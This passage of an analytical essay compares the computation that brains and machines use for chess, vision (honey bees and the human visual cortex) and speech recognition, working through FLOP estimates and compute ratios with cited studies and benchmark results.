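At its rated 70 million instructions per second, a 486 runs 1.3e10 instructions in a three-minute move. The rating is plausible because it is below the chip's maximum of one instruction per clock cycle, which at 100 MHz is 100 million a second, or 1.8e10 per move. Dividing 70 million by the 1,050 to 1,500 positions a second estimated above gives 47,000 to 67,000 instructions per position, not far from Hsu's 40,000.

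If 83,000 positions are enough, the chip needs about a minute, or roughly 4e9 to 6e9 instructions. If hammerklavier's rating is right, it needs closer to 4e10 instructions. A reasonable middle figure is 1.3e10 instructions, which takes the full three minutes.

Dividing the brain's 1.8e15 to 1.8e17 FLOP by the machine's 1.3e10 gives a compute ratio between 140,000 and 14 million. This range covers uncertainty in the task share but not in the whole-brain estimate. With a central task share of 10%, the ratio is 1.4 million. The errors, in orders of magnitude, are 2 for the whole-brain estimate, 1 for the task share and 0.5 for the machine's compute. They combine to √(4 + 1 + 0.25), or 2.3, so the ratio ranges from about 7,000 to 280 million.

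In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, by 4–2, which allows a comparison that doesn't rely on ratings from games between programs. Fandom's *Deep Blue* reports that Deep Fritz ran on a personal computer with two Intel Core 2 Duo chips and searched 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. Together the chips had four cores running at about 3 GHz, and each core could complete at most four instructions per cycle, so the program could use at most about 4.8e10 instructions per second, or 9e12 per move. Before allowing for error in the brain estimate, Kramnik's brain therefore used at least 200 times as much computation as the program if the task share is 1%, and at least 20,000 times as much if the whole brain is counted. This advantage is much smaller than the 486's, but calculating it doesn't require extrapolating how the program would have done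 against a person.

### Searching less and judging more

Stockfish 8 evaluates many positions quickly but rather crudely. Newer programs evaluate each position more accurately, so they can examine fewer.

Since version 12, in 2020, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network. Most of the weights are in the first layer, but one move changes only a few pieces, so the program adjusts that layer's previous totals instead of recalculating them. In the original design, the remaining layers use 2 × (512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32), or about 35,000 operations, per position. A TalkChess member called Milos put this version at 2400 Elo with only 500 to 1,000 positions per move. In Hippke's table, Stockfish 8 needs about 17,000 positions per move to reach that rating. If the same advantage held at Kasparov's level, a few thousand positions per move would be enough, or roughly 3e8 operations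 including the rest of the program's work. I wouldn't put much weight on this guess, because it relies on a forum post.

The network also takes up about 20 megabytes, and a reply to hammerklavier noted that most 486 machines lacked the roughly 32 megabytes of memory needed to run it. In a 2025 TalkChess thread, *The future of computer chess*, Thorsten Czub argues that an improvement that doesn't fit into an old machine's memory may be hardware progress rather than software progress. That seems right for dating the hardware overhang, but it doesn't affect the compute ratio, which counts only operations.

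Larger networks can play well without looking ahead. In 2024 Google DeepMind used 10 million games to train a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluation of a move. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the best. Scoring a move means processing about 80 tokens, so a choice among 30 legal moves takes 2 × 2.7e8 × 80 × 30, or 1.3e12 FLOP, about a hundred times what the 486 uses. Stockfish had already searched ahead to produce the training examples, so part of the computation moved from playing to training. The network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess, whose ratings aren't on the same scale as Kasparov's. Later that year, Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers matched its strength with a thirtieth of the computation by changing how the network represents the board.

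Fast games affect the ratio because a person with five seconds per move uses far less computation than one with three minutes. The table accounts for this. It uses a whole-brain rate of 1e15 FLOP/s, and its last column covers task shares from 1% to 100%.

| Program | Positions per move | Operations per move | Person's time | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 36 billion | 1.4e15 | 180 s | 1.3 to 125 |
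| Stockfish 8 on a 486 | 83,000 to 270,000 | 1.3e10 | 180 s | 140,000 to 14 million |
| Stockfish with a small network (rough guess) | a few thousand | 3e8 | 180 s | 6 million to 600 million |
| DeepMind's network without search | 1, scored for about 30 moves | 1.3e12 | 5 s | 38 to 3,800 |

A general-purpose language model can use more computation than any of the later programs. One with 100 billion active parameters that writes 5,000 tokens before it moves uses about 1e15 FLOP, nearly as much as Deep Blue, regardless of how well it plays. The amount of computation used to play chess therefore depends heavily on the program's method.

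### What people do instead

Human players examine very few positions. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, asked 48 Swiss players to think aloud while they chose a move in a position that the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had used in the 1940s. The twelve masters mentioned 58 positions on average, at 4.8 a minute, and players two classes below them mentioned 57. The masters chose better moves, looked at fewer first moves (3.2, against 6.5 for the weaker players) and followed each a little deeper. De Groot had found that even grandmasters seldom considered more than 100 continuations.

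Strong players search more when positions are harder. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) found that strong masters given complex positions sometimes searched ten times as much as players in earlier studies. In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli tested six grandmasters and five international masters. These players searched faster than weaker players and much faster than the players in older studies, but the results still supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

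At 4.8 positions a minute, a master considers about 14 in three minutes, or perhaps 140 if the position is complex. Stockfish on the 486 needs at least 83,000. If chess uses 1% of the brain, the master uses about 1e14 FLOP on each of those 14 positions, while the 486 uses around 50,000 instructions per position. The brain's apparent extra computation therefore all goes into evaluating positions. However, people can report only the positions they are aware of, and the brain may reject many others before they reach awareness.

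Gobet's results suggest that this judgement helps players choose good moves. A player's Elo rating explained 29% of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves, and still explained 18% after he controlled for how many positions the player had searched and how deeply. He argues that masters store thousands of familiar patterns of pieces, along with the moves and plans that go with them. Recognising a pattern brings a good move to mind and shows the player when to stop calculating.

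Chess is only about 1,500 years old, too recent for brains to have evolved to play it, so the ratio of 1.4 million is an upper limit on the machine's advantage at tasks brains did evolve to do. The true ratio for those tasks may be far lower, because much of what the master's brain does during a game could be general-purpose recognition that the 486 doesn't perform.

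## Vision

Vision gives better evidence than chess of whether brains use more computation than they need, because brains evolved to see but not to play chess. Two published comparisons test this, one between a small image network and a honey bee, and the other between larger networks and the human visual cortex.

### The honey bee

Eleni Shor made the bee comparison in December 2020 as an intern at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Carlsmith's report. She wanted to check a suggestion by her colleague Ajeya Cotra that image networks were about as capable as bees while using a similar amount of computation.

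The bees' score comes from a 2004 experiment by Zhang, Srinivasan, Zhu and Wong. Each bee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, passed through a small hole and faced four more pictures, each with a tube beside it. Only the tube beside the matching picture led to sugar water. During training, the matching picture was always identical to the sample, and each bee made about 80 rewarded visits over three days.

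The experimenters then kept a familiar picture as the sample, such as a star-shaped flower, but made the four choices new pictures: another star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. The bees landed on the picture from the right category about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They had done no better when the correct choice was identical to the sample. Shor suspects that their eyesight held them back, because the pictures hung so far away that each covered only about 20 by 20 pixels of a bee's view.

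For the machine, Shor needed a network that also learns new categories from very few examples. Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, trained such a network on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. In each test, the network received one labelled picture from each of five categories absent from its training, then had to assign a new picture to one of the five. It turned each picture into a long list of numbers and fitted a simple rule to separate the five labelled lists. It assigned 72.8% of the new pictures to the right category.

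Picking the right picture from five is harder than picking it from four. A bee that knew the answer 47% of the time and otherwise guessed would score 60% with four pictures and 57% with five. Shor's own conversion gives 55% for five. The network was therefore more accurate than the bees. Shor chose it because the other networks on the list at the time were even more accurate.

Shor estimated the bee's computation using Carlsmith's method for people. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. If 0.3 spikes a second cross each synapse and each spike takes 10 FLOP to model, the synapses need 3e9 FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires takes about 1e4 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1e10 in all, so the whole brain needs 1.3e10 FLOP/s. The mushroom bodies, the main centres of learning in an insect's brain, contain about a third of a bee's neurons, so Shor attributed a third of the total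 to the task. At five seconds per choice, that comes to 2e10 FLOP. Shor estimated that the network uses 2e7 FLOP, which gives a compute ratio of 1,000.

### Recounting the network

The 2e7 estimate is much too low. Shor had no published count for this network, so Shor scaled down the computation of ResNet-18, a related design, in proportion to the number of layers and pixels. Shor expected a direct count to be more accurate but didn't know how to do one.

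Lee and colleagues describe the network in enough detail to count its FLOP directly. It has four blocks, each with three layers of 3-by-3 filters, and the height and width of the picture halve after each block. The second layer has 64 channels in, 64 channels out and a 32-by-32 grid, so by the formula for convolutional layers it needs 2 × 9 × 64 × 64 × 1,024, or 7.5e7 FLOP. That is nearly four times what Shor allowed for the whole network.

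| Block | Grid | Output channels | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 1.5e8 |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 160 | 2.8e8 |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 320 | 2.9e8 |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 640 | 2.9e8 |
| **Total** | | | **1.0e9** |

With this total, the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 20. Most of the difference arises because ResNet-18 shrinks a picture fourfold in each direction before it reaches most of the layers, whereas this network processes it at full size from the start, which accounts for a factor of about 16. Its wider layers add a factor of about 1.5. Shor's starting figure for ResNet-18 also seems to count a multiply-add as one operation, which accounts for another factor of two.

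The ratio of 20 still isn't a fair comparison, because the network's figure covers one picture and the bee's covers five (the sample and the four choices). A network doing the bee's task would have to process all five, which reduces the ratio to about 4.

A larger correction goes in the other direction, because the network scores 72.8%, well above the bees' roughly 55%, and higher accuracy takes more computation. Lee and colleagues also list an older method, prototypical networks, that scores 55.5% on the same test. It uses four layers of 64 filters, which by the same formula need only 2.8e7 FLOP per picture. Shor's 2e7 happens to be nearly right for this smaller network.

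| Network | Score among five | FLOP per picture | Ratio, one picture | Ratio, five pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's estimate | 72.8% | 2e7 | 1,000 | 200 |
| The same network, recounted | 72.8% | 1.0e9 | 20 | 4 |
| Four-layer network | 55.5% | 2.8e7 | 700 | 140 |

The four-layer network looks like the better match, but Shor thought the bees' pictures were somewhat harder than the network's, since two of the four categories were flowers that look much alike. A network that scores 55.5% on the easier pictures might do worse than a bee on the bees' pictures. The right figure is therefore probably between 4 and 140, and the geometric mean of those two numbers is about 24.

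### How far to trust the bee's side

The bee's 2e10 FLOP is less certain than either network's count, partly because the five seconds are a guess. The ratio falls to about 5 if a bee chooses in one second and rises to about 70 if it takes 15 seconds. The task share may also be too low, because Shor left out the optic lobes, which process visual information before it reaches the mushroom bodies. Counting the whole brain would triple the ratio.

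Carlsmith allows a wide range for the computation needed to model one neuron or one synapse, and applying those ranges to a bee gives about 2e8 to 1e12 FLOP/s for its brain. The errors in orders of magnitude are about 2 for the brain, 0.5 for the task share, 0.5 for the time and 0.8 for the choice of network. They combine to √(4 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.64), or about 2.3, so the ratio ranges from about 0.1 to 4,000.

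Even this range assumes that the whole region works on the task for the full five seconds. If only 0.3% to 10% of it does, as Carlsmith guessed for the human visual cortex, a ratio of 1,000 would still be between 3 and 100, which Shor found somewhat reassuring. But a ratio of 24 would fall to between 0.07 and 2.4, so the bee might well use no more computation than the network.

Rohin Shah objected that a bee's vision does far more than the network. Bees have learned to recognise human faces and to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's. Shah guessed that the network's narrowness had inflated the ratio by a factor of about 50. He therefore divided 1,000 by 50 to estimate that a "transformative" AI, one capable enough to reshape the economy, would have a 20-fold advantage over the human brain. Shor had used the full 1,000 to argue that such AI would arrive earlier.

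Shah got his 20 by accepting Shor's arithmetic and correcting for breadth, while the 20 in the recount comes from correcting only the arithmetic. Both corrections apply. Dividing 24 by 50 gives about 0.5, so by Shah's reasoning a transformative AI would need about twice as much computation as a human brain. Shah called his factor of 50 a "rough guess", and the bee comparison can't really support a conclusion about human-level AI in either direction.

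### A network modelled on the bee

More recent work suggests that bees need very little computation for some visual tasks. In *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025) simulated the path from a bee's eye to its mushroom bodies. In their model, 5,625 light receptors feed successive layers of 625, 250 and 50 neurons. A final stage learns which patterns bring a reward.

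The model scans a pattern as a bee does when it flies past a flower, taking five overlapping views from left to right. Each of its 50 neurons combines all five. When the model scanned only the lower half of the patterns at a bee's normal speed, as real bees tend to, it could tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign at least 96% of the time. When it scanned the whole pattern, it was right about 60% of the time, and it did no better when it didn't move.

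The largest set of connections runs from 625 neurons to 250, so it needs 2 × 625 × 250 = 3.1e5 FLOP per view, or 1.6e6 FLOP for all five views. Simulating the spikes and the learning stage probably brings the total to several million FLOP. By Shor's estimate, a bee uses 4e9 FLOP in a one-second scan, which is high hundreds or low thousands of times more than the simulation uses.

We can conclude little from that number. Telling two crosses apart is far easier than sorting photographs, and the researchers gave the model its scanning path, which a real bee has to work out and fly. The model also failed on patterns that bees can learn, in which the arrangement of bars across four quarters matters. MaBouDi and colleagues think it would need longer and more flexible scans to combine the parts of these patterns.

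The bee model could still tell human faces apart at better than chance when its last visual stage was reduced from 50 neurons to 36, but 16 were too few. Lars Chittka, one of the researchers, calls such numbers "staggeringly small" in University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*. But the 36 are only the neurons that pass visual information on to the learning stage, and thousands of simulated cells come before them.

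The model's best idea may be to save computation by looking in the right place. An ordinary image network processes the whole picture, including the irrelevant parts. If bees and people avoid much of that work by moving their eyes, their brains may need less computation for a visual task than we would estimate from the size of the brain region involved.

### The human visual cortex

The visual cortex, at the back of the human brain, processes information from the eyes in stages. The first stage, V1, responds mostly to simple features such as edges, and later stages respond to whole objects. Carlsmith examined whether image networks could be used to estimate how much computation this tissue needs. He calls this approach the functional method. It takes the computation a machine uses to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The mechanistic method, which he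 trusts more, adds up the computation needed to model neurons and synapses.

Some evidence suggests that the networks and the cortex work alike. Networks trained only to label photographs are among the best predictors of cell activity in the visual cortex. One accounted for 51.6% of the predictable variation in the activity of monkey V1 cells, and another accounted for about half of the predictable variation in a late stage of the visual cortex. Their early layers also contain edge detectors much like those in V1.

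But much of V1's activity has little to do with the picture in front of the animal. In one study, the picture explained more than 15% of the activity in only about half of 307 monkey V1 cells. In mice, V1 cells also respond to the animal's movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze. Kate Storrs, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, said that naming the main object in an image is a tiny part of what the visual system can do.

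Carlsmith's comparison uses EfficientNet-B2, a low-compute image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second. At about that rate, people can no longer distinguish individual frames. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a LessWrong post, makes the same kind of comparison with CoAtNet-7, one of the most accurate networks of its day, which needs 2.6e12 FLOP per picture, or 2.6e13 FLOP/s at the same rate.

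The post compares CoAtNet-7 with V1, which has about 280 million neurons, or 0.3% of the brain's total. If V1 does 0.3% of the brain's computation, it does 3e12 FLOP/s. That is 300 times as much as the lean classifier uses, but about a tenth of what CoAtNet-7 uses. Whether the brain or the machine appears to use less computation therefore depends on which network is compared with V1.

*CoAtNet* (2021), the paper that introduced this family of networks, gives costs for its smaller members, which fill in the range between the two:

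| Network | FLOP/s at ten pictures a second | Compute ratio | Range for a whole brain of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | 1e10 | 300 | 3 to 30,000 |
| CoAtNet-0 | 4.2e10 | 70 | 0.7 to 7,000 |
| CoAtNet-4, large pictures | 3.6e12 | 0.8 | 0.008 to 80 |
| CoAtNet-7 | 2.6e13 | 0.1 | 0.001 to 10 |

These counts probably treat a multiply-add as one operation. If so, every ratio should be half as large, but that is a small change compared with the 2,600-fold difference between the first and last rows.

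Most of that factor goes toward small gains in accuracy. CoAtNet-0's first guess is right for 81.6% of pictures in the standard test, while CoAtNet-4 uses 86 times as much computation and reaches 88.1%. Part of that gain came from extra training pictures, which don't add computation when the network runs. With more training data, CoAtNet-2 rose from 85.7% to 87.1% using the same number of operations per picture.

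To choose between the rows, we need to know how well people do on the same test. Carlsmith cites a person who looked at 1,500 of the test pictures and included the right label among five guesses 94.9% of the time. GoogLeNet, from 2014, scored 93.2% on the same pictures. It uses 3.0e9 FLOP per picture, so at ten pictures a second the ratio is 100. A network that uses this little computation is enough for labeling photographs from this test, so CoAtNet-7 is the wrong network to compare with people on this task.

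### Whether V1 is the right part of the brain

Using V1 to estimate the computation the brain needs to classify images introduces two errors, which may roughly cancel. The estimate leaves out the later stages of the visual cortex, which the task also requires, but it includes much other work that V1 does. Suppose the whole visual cortex does a tenth of the brain's computation, or 1e14 FLOP/s. If classifying images takes 0.3% to 10% of the visual cortex's computation, as Carlsmith guessed, the task uses 3e11 to 1e13 FLOP/s. The figure for V1 is near the middle of this range.

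Counting neurons may also understate V1's share, because more than half of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most have few synapses. V1 is about 1% of the brain by volume, and using that figure would triple every ratio in the table.

Adjusting for resolution, by contrast, reduces the classifier's advantage. A typical classifier receives a picture as about 150,000 numbers, while each optic nerve has roughly a million fibres. Enlarging the pictures to match would multiply the lean classifier's computation by about seven and reduce the ratio of biological to artificial computation from 300 to about 45. The post on CoAtNet-7 suggests a much larger correction based on the eye's 120 million rods (cells that detect dim light), but the retina compresses their signals before the brain receives them.

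The post then multiplies CoAtNet-7's computation by the ratio of the brain's neurons to V1's, and gets 8e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The same calculation with EfficientNet-B2 gives 3e12 FLOP/s. Carlsmith took visual-cortex estimates only as weak evidence that his range of 1e13 to 1e17 isn't much too low, and the gap between these two results supports his caution. Such estimates can't be used in a compute ratio for vision, because they assume that the brain needs as much computation as the machine, so the ratio would always be 1.

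The post's author was looking for a brain region whose whole job a machine could do, and realised only after collecting most of the figures that V1 didn't qualify. The brain stitches together the series of mostly blurred glimpses that the eye takes in, builds something like a three-dimensional model of the scene, and follows objects as they move or pass out of sight. CoAtNet-7 does none of this, and when it processes ten pictures a second, it is labelling ten unrelated photographs.

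### Whether machines see as well as people

Even at naming objects, early networks matched people only under favourable conditions. In a 2018 experiment that Carlsmith describes, people and networks identified objects shown for a fifth of a second. The networks were more than 5% more accurate on ordinary pictures, but people generally did better on distorted ones. Thompson and colleagues also cite a 45% drop in networks' accuracy on objects in unusual poses, but this drop partly disappeared within about a year. By 2020, the best network's five guesses included the right answer for 80% of those pictures.

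The standard test also covers only 1,000 categories. By one generous estimate, people can distinguish 30,000 kinds of object, and they know about 5,000 faces. They can also recognise particular things, such as their own mug. A network with more categories might not need much more computation, since it could use the same early layers for all of them, but nobody has measured how much it would need to match a person across the whole range.

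General-purpose AI models have since replaced classifiers as the natural comparison. They can answer open questions about a picture, but vision remains one of their weaker abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers across the test.

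Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it in advance, so the 73% doesn't measure how often models misread ordinary pictures. The more informative finding is that letting the models use more runtime compute to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text. This may be because a model that has misread a picture gains little by reasoning further from the misreading.

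The gap is much wider when a question depends on understanding a scene. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a test with 288 images and 234 video clips. Some questions ask whether two more books would fit on a shelf, or which way the wind is blowing a flag. People scored 93.1%, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%:

| | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
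|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 94.1% | 55.6% | 51.3% |
| Video | 91.9% | 51.1% | 36.5% |
| Physical and spatial questions | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% |
| Social questions | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% |

Partly correct answers to these questions score nothing, because an answer must meet every point in a human-written marking scheme. People were marked by the same rule and still scored nearly 40 points higher. The spatial questions involve depth, since a model has to judge what would fit in a space or what someone standing elsewhere in the scene could see. They also require reasoning, so a wrong answer could come from misjudging depth or from faulty reasoning, and the score doesn't show which.

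No machine yet understands scenes as well as people do, so we can't calculate a compute ratio, but we can roughly compare the computation each side uses now. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters turns a picture into 1,000 tokens and writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning. It uses 2 × 1e11 × 6,000, or 1.2e15 FLOP. A person who answers in five seconds with a tenth of the brain uses 5e14 FLOP. The developers of the leading models don't publish their sizes, so the model's figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If that figure is about right, the model uses more than twice as much computation as the person and gets only about half of the answers right. Unless better designs reduce the computation needed, the first machine to match people at understanding scenes could have a compute ratio below 1.

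## Speech recognition

Speech recognition means turning speech into written words. It doesn't include understanding them; a typist can transcribe a lecture on patent law without following the argument. Machines come much closer to people at this narrow task than at understanding a scene, which makes it fairer to compare their computation. People also evolved to follow speech, though evolution favored catching the meaning over transcribing every word.

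The task still takes some knowledge of language. "Knight" and "night" sound the same, and only the rest of the sentence shows which one to write.

### From sound to text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) introduced Whisper, an OpenAI speech recogniser that other developers still use as a reference point. Whisper first turns a recording into a spectrogram, a grid showing the strength of the sound in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The inner ear also sorts sound by frequency, because different places along it respond to different pitches.

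A neural network called the encoder then processes 30 seconds of the grid at a time. Its first layers halve the number of columns, which leaves 50 positions per second, or 1,500 in all. The later layers compare every position with every other, so the sounds around a slurred word help identify it. A second network, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the tokens it has already written.

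The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of words the machine got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine writes "the cat sat on a big mat", it makes one substitution and one insertion in six words, an error rate of 33%. Added words can push the rate above 100%. *Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) found that Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating itself, which in the worst case took the rate above 2,000%.

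Two scores are comparable only if the testers tidied the transcripts the same way. Radford and colleagues removed harmless differences, such as punctuation and spelling, before scoring, which halved the error rate on some tests. The score also counts every word equally. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes two recognisers that both had error rates near 10% on the same recordings, but one got 87% of the phone numbers, file paths and similar values right and the other got 79%.

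### Operations per second of audio

Whisper Large has 1.55 billion parameters. Its encoder and decoder each have 32 layers with a width of 1,280. An encoder layer of this design has 12 × 1,280² weights, which makes 6.3e8 for the whole encoder. A decoder layer has 16 × 1,280², because it needs extra weights to consult the encoder's output. With the vocabulary, the decoder comes to about 9e8. People speak at about four tokens a second, so the operations per second of audio are:

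| Part of the work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | 2 × 6.3e8 × 50 | 6.3e10 |
| Comparing positions | 4 × 1,280 × 32 × 1,500² ÷ 30 | 1.2e10 |
| Preparing the encoder's output for the decoder | 2 × 1.05e8 × 50 | 1.0e10 |
| Writing the transcript | 2 × 8e8 × 4 | 6e9 |
| **Total** | | **9e10** |

The true figure can be much higher for short recordings. Whisper pads every input to 30 seconds, as *Flavors of Moonshine* (2025) points out, so its encoder does as much computation for a 3-second clip as for a 30-second one.

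Newer recognisers save computation by shortening the sequence before most of the layers process it. Cohere Transcribe, which has 2 billion parameters, led a public ranking of English recognisers when Cohere (2026) released it in March. More than 90% of its parameters are in its Fast-Conformer encoder. Encoders of this type normally keep only 12.5 positions per second of audio, so this one needs about 2 × 1.8e9 × 12.5 = 4.5e10 FLOP per second of audio, and the decoder brings the total to about 5e10. NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT, which has 600 million parameters and the same type of encoder, needs about 1.5e10.

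Running speeds provide a check on these counts. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the speeds of 74 open recognisers on an A100, a chip with a peak of about 3.1e14 FLOP/s. Parakeet transcribed audio 3,390 times faster than real time, so it can't have used more than 9e10 FLOP per second of audio. The estimate of 1.5e10 would put it at 16% of the chip's peak, which is plausible. Cohere Transcribe ran at 525 times real time, so it used at most 6e11 FLOP per second of audio.

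Accuracy doesn't always improve with size. Voxtral Small, which uses a language model with 24 billion parameters as its decoder, ran at only 54 times real time. Its error rate averaged 6.6% across the English tests, compared with 6.1% for Parakeet and 5.4% for Cohere Transcribe. *Moonshine v2* (Kudlur, King and colleagues, 2026) describes Moonshine v2 Medium, a 245-million-parameter recogniser for phones and laptops. By the same method, it needs about 1.3e10 FLOP, a seventh of Whisper Large's total. Its error rate averaged 6.7%, compared with 7.4% for the 2023 version of Whisper Large.

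Boumedine (2026), in *Streaming Speech Recognition on a Microcontroller*, ran a far smaller recogniser, Kroko, on a 400 MHz chip of the kind that controls household gadgets. Kroko's encoder has six groups of layers that run at between 6.25 and 50 positions per second, and the slowest group holds nearly half of the weights. Multiplying each group's weights by its rate and summing gives 7.7e8 multiply-adds, or 1.5e9 operations, per second of speech. The first layers and the search for the best transcript probably raise this to about 2e9, mostly on 8-bit whole numbers. The chip processes 1.28 seconds of speech in 0.9 seconds, so it can keep up with a live speaker.

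### What people score on the same recordings

Researchers at Microsoft made the best-known claim of "human parity" in 2016 and 2017, for recorded telephone conversations. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) describes their test. One professional transcribed each recording, and a second checked the transcript. Measured against an existing reference transcript, the professionals had error rates of 5.9% on one set of calls and 11.3% on another, while the machine had error rates of 5.8% and 11%.

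The margins are so small that the claim depends on how carefully the human transcribers worked. A team at IBM soon measured human error rates of 5.1% and 6.8% on the same two sets, which would put the machine well behind people on the second. Human transcribers also produced the reference transcript, so some of the "errors" counted against the people and the machine may have been correct.

Radford and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that the machines in such tests had usually been trained on thousands of similar recordings and the people hadn't. In a 2015 study, people had an error rate of 5.8% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Machines trained on other LibriSpeech readings soon did better. But machines that equalled a person on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as that person on other kinds of recording.

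Whisper wasn't trained on the recordings used to test it, so its results are more informative. Radford and colleagues sent 25 recordings of broadcasts, phone calls and meetings to four human transcription services. The services' combined error rate was less than one percentage point lower than Whisper's. A fifth service, whose transcribers had computer assistance, had an error rate 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's.

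De Oliveira and colleagues compared how well people and several speech recognition systems transcribe noisy speech. Twenty volunteers transcribed clips that averaged 11 seconds, with background noise ranging from slightly louder than the voice to a tenth of its power. The volunteers got 85.6% of the words right, Whisper Base, which has 74 million parameters, got 85.4%, and Parakeet got 95.0%. Professional transcribers might well have done better than the volunteers, who got only 95.1% right even without noise.

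Careful people may still transcribe ordinary broadcasts more accurately than machines do. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports that a machine's transcripts differed from a person's in 5.1% of words, while two people who transcribed the same clips differed in 2.6%.

### The compute ratio

The sizes of the brain's hearing and speech areas give a rough estimate of how much of the brain speech recognition uses. The primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, is only about 0.2% of the brain by volume. The whole upper ridge of the temporal lobe, which picks out speech sounds, is about 2%. Adding the other language areas could bring the total to 10% or more. These figures are approximate, and *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* also found good numbers harder to get for hearing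 than for vision.

If speech recognition takes 2% of the brain's computation, the central estimate, a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s uses 2e13 FLOP per second of speech. The uncertainty is 2 orders of magnitude for the whole brain's computation, 1 for the share used on speech and 0.3 for the machine's computation. Combined in quadrature, these make the ratio between brain and machine uncertain by a factor of about 180 in each direction.

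| Recogniser | FLOP per second of audio | Compute ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large | 9e10 | 220 | 1.2 to 40,000 |
| Cohere Transcribe | 5e10 | 400 | 2 to 70,000 |
| Parakeet TDT | 1.5e10 | 1,300 | 7 to 240,000 |
| Moonshine v2 Medium | 1.3e10 | 1,500 | 8 to 280,000 |
| Whisper Base, on 11-second clips | 9e9 | 2,200 | 12 to 400,000 |
| Kroko on a microcontroller | 2e9 | 10,000 | 55 to 1.8 million |

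The two Whisper rows are the most useful because those models scored about the same as people on the same recordings. Whisper Large roughly matched professionals on varied recordings, with a ratio of 220, and Whisper Base matched volunteers on speech in noise, with a ratio of 2,200. Whisper Base would need 3.6e9 FLOP if the audio filled its 30-second window, but the clips were 11 seconds long, and padding them raised the figure to 9e9.

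Kroko's figure of 10,000 is probably too high for a fair comparison. Its error rate on LibriSpeech's clean recordings is 4.3%, lower than the 5.8% measured for people in 2015. But its error rate rises to 16% on another set of read sentences, many of them very quiet, and to nearly 20% on recordings that volunteers made for a public collection. People would probably make fewer errors than Kroko on both.

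All of these ratios may be too high, because people also use the same 2% of the brain to identify the speaker, notice sarcasm and follow music. On the other hand, human transcribers often listen more than once. The volunteers in the noise test could replay each clip, and anyone who listened twice used about twice as much computation as the table assumes.

### Clean speech, accents and noise in 2026

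Machines now clearly outperform people at transcribing clean recordings of English read aloud. Cohere Transcribe has an error rate of 1.25% on LibriSpeech's clean recordings, and the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports 1.19% for a recogniser from Alibaba. Differences this small no longer show much about which machine is better, and developers can tune their systems to a public test. Hugging Face announced in May 2026 that its leaderboard would also include private recordings in several accents (*Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*).

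Results for accents and dialects vary much more. Alibaba's recogniser has an average character error rate of 9.4% across 16 Chinese dialects. On the Wenzhou dialect, where the task was to write the meaning in Mandarin, its error rate was 14%, compared with about 65% for two competing systems. Many Mandarin speakers can't follow Wenzhou speech, so the fair human comparison is with someone who grew up hearing it.

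Young children's speech is also difficult for recognisers. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* reports that a recogniser built for children's speech had an error rate of 5% with speakers aged 12 and over, but 31% with three- and four-year-olds. There is no human score for those recordings, and adults also miss a good deal of what an unfamiliar three-year-old says.

The best machines beat the volunteers in background noise, but guessing likely words from the context may partly explain this. Results were more mixed in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), where people and machines transcribed licence plate numbers, which provide very little context, from damaged radio recordings. People did significantly better than Google's recogniser, but a system based on Whisper beat them when the bursts of damage were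 short.

### Several people talking at once

A second voice is harder for a speech recogniser to filter out than traffic or fan noise. It occupies the same frequencies as the first voice, and the two add together in the spectrogram. It also consists of real words, so the recogniser can't use language patterns to reject it as noise. Most recognisers produce a single stream of text, so they drop one speaker or mix both speakers' words when two people talk at once.

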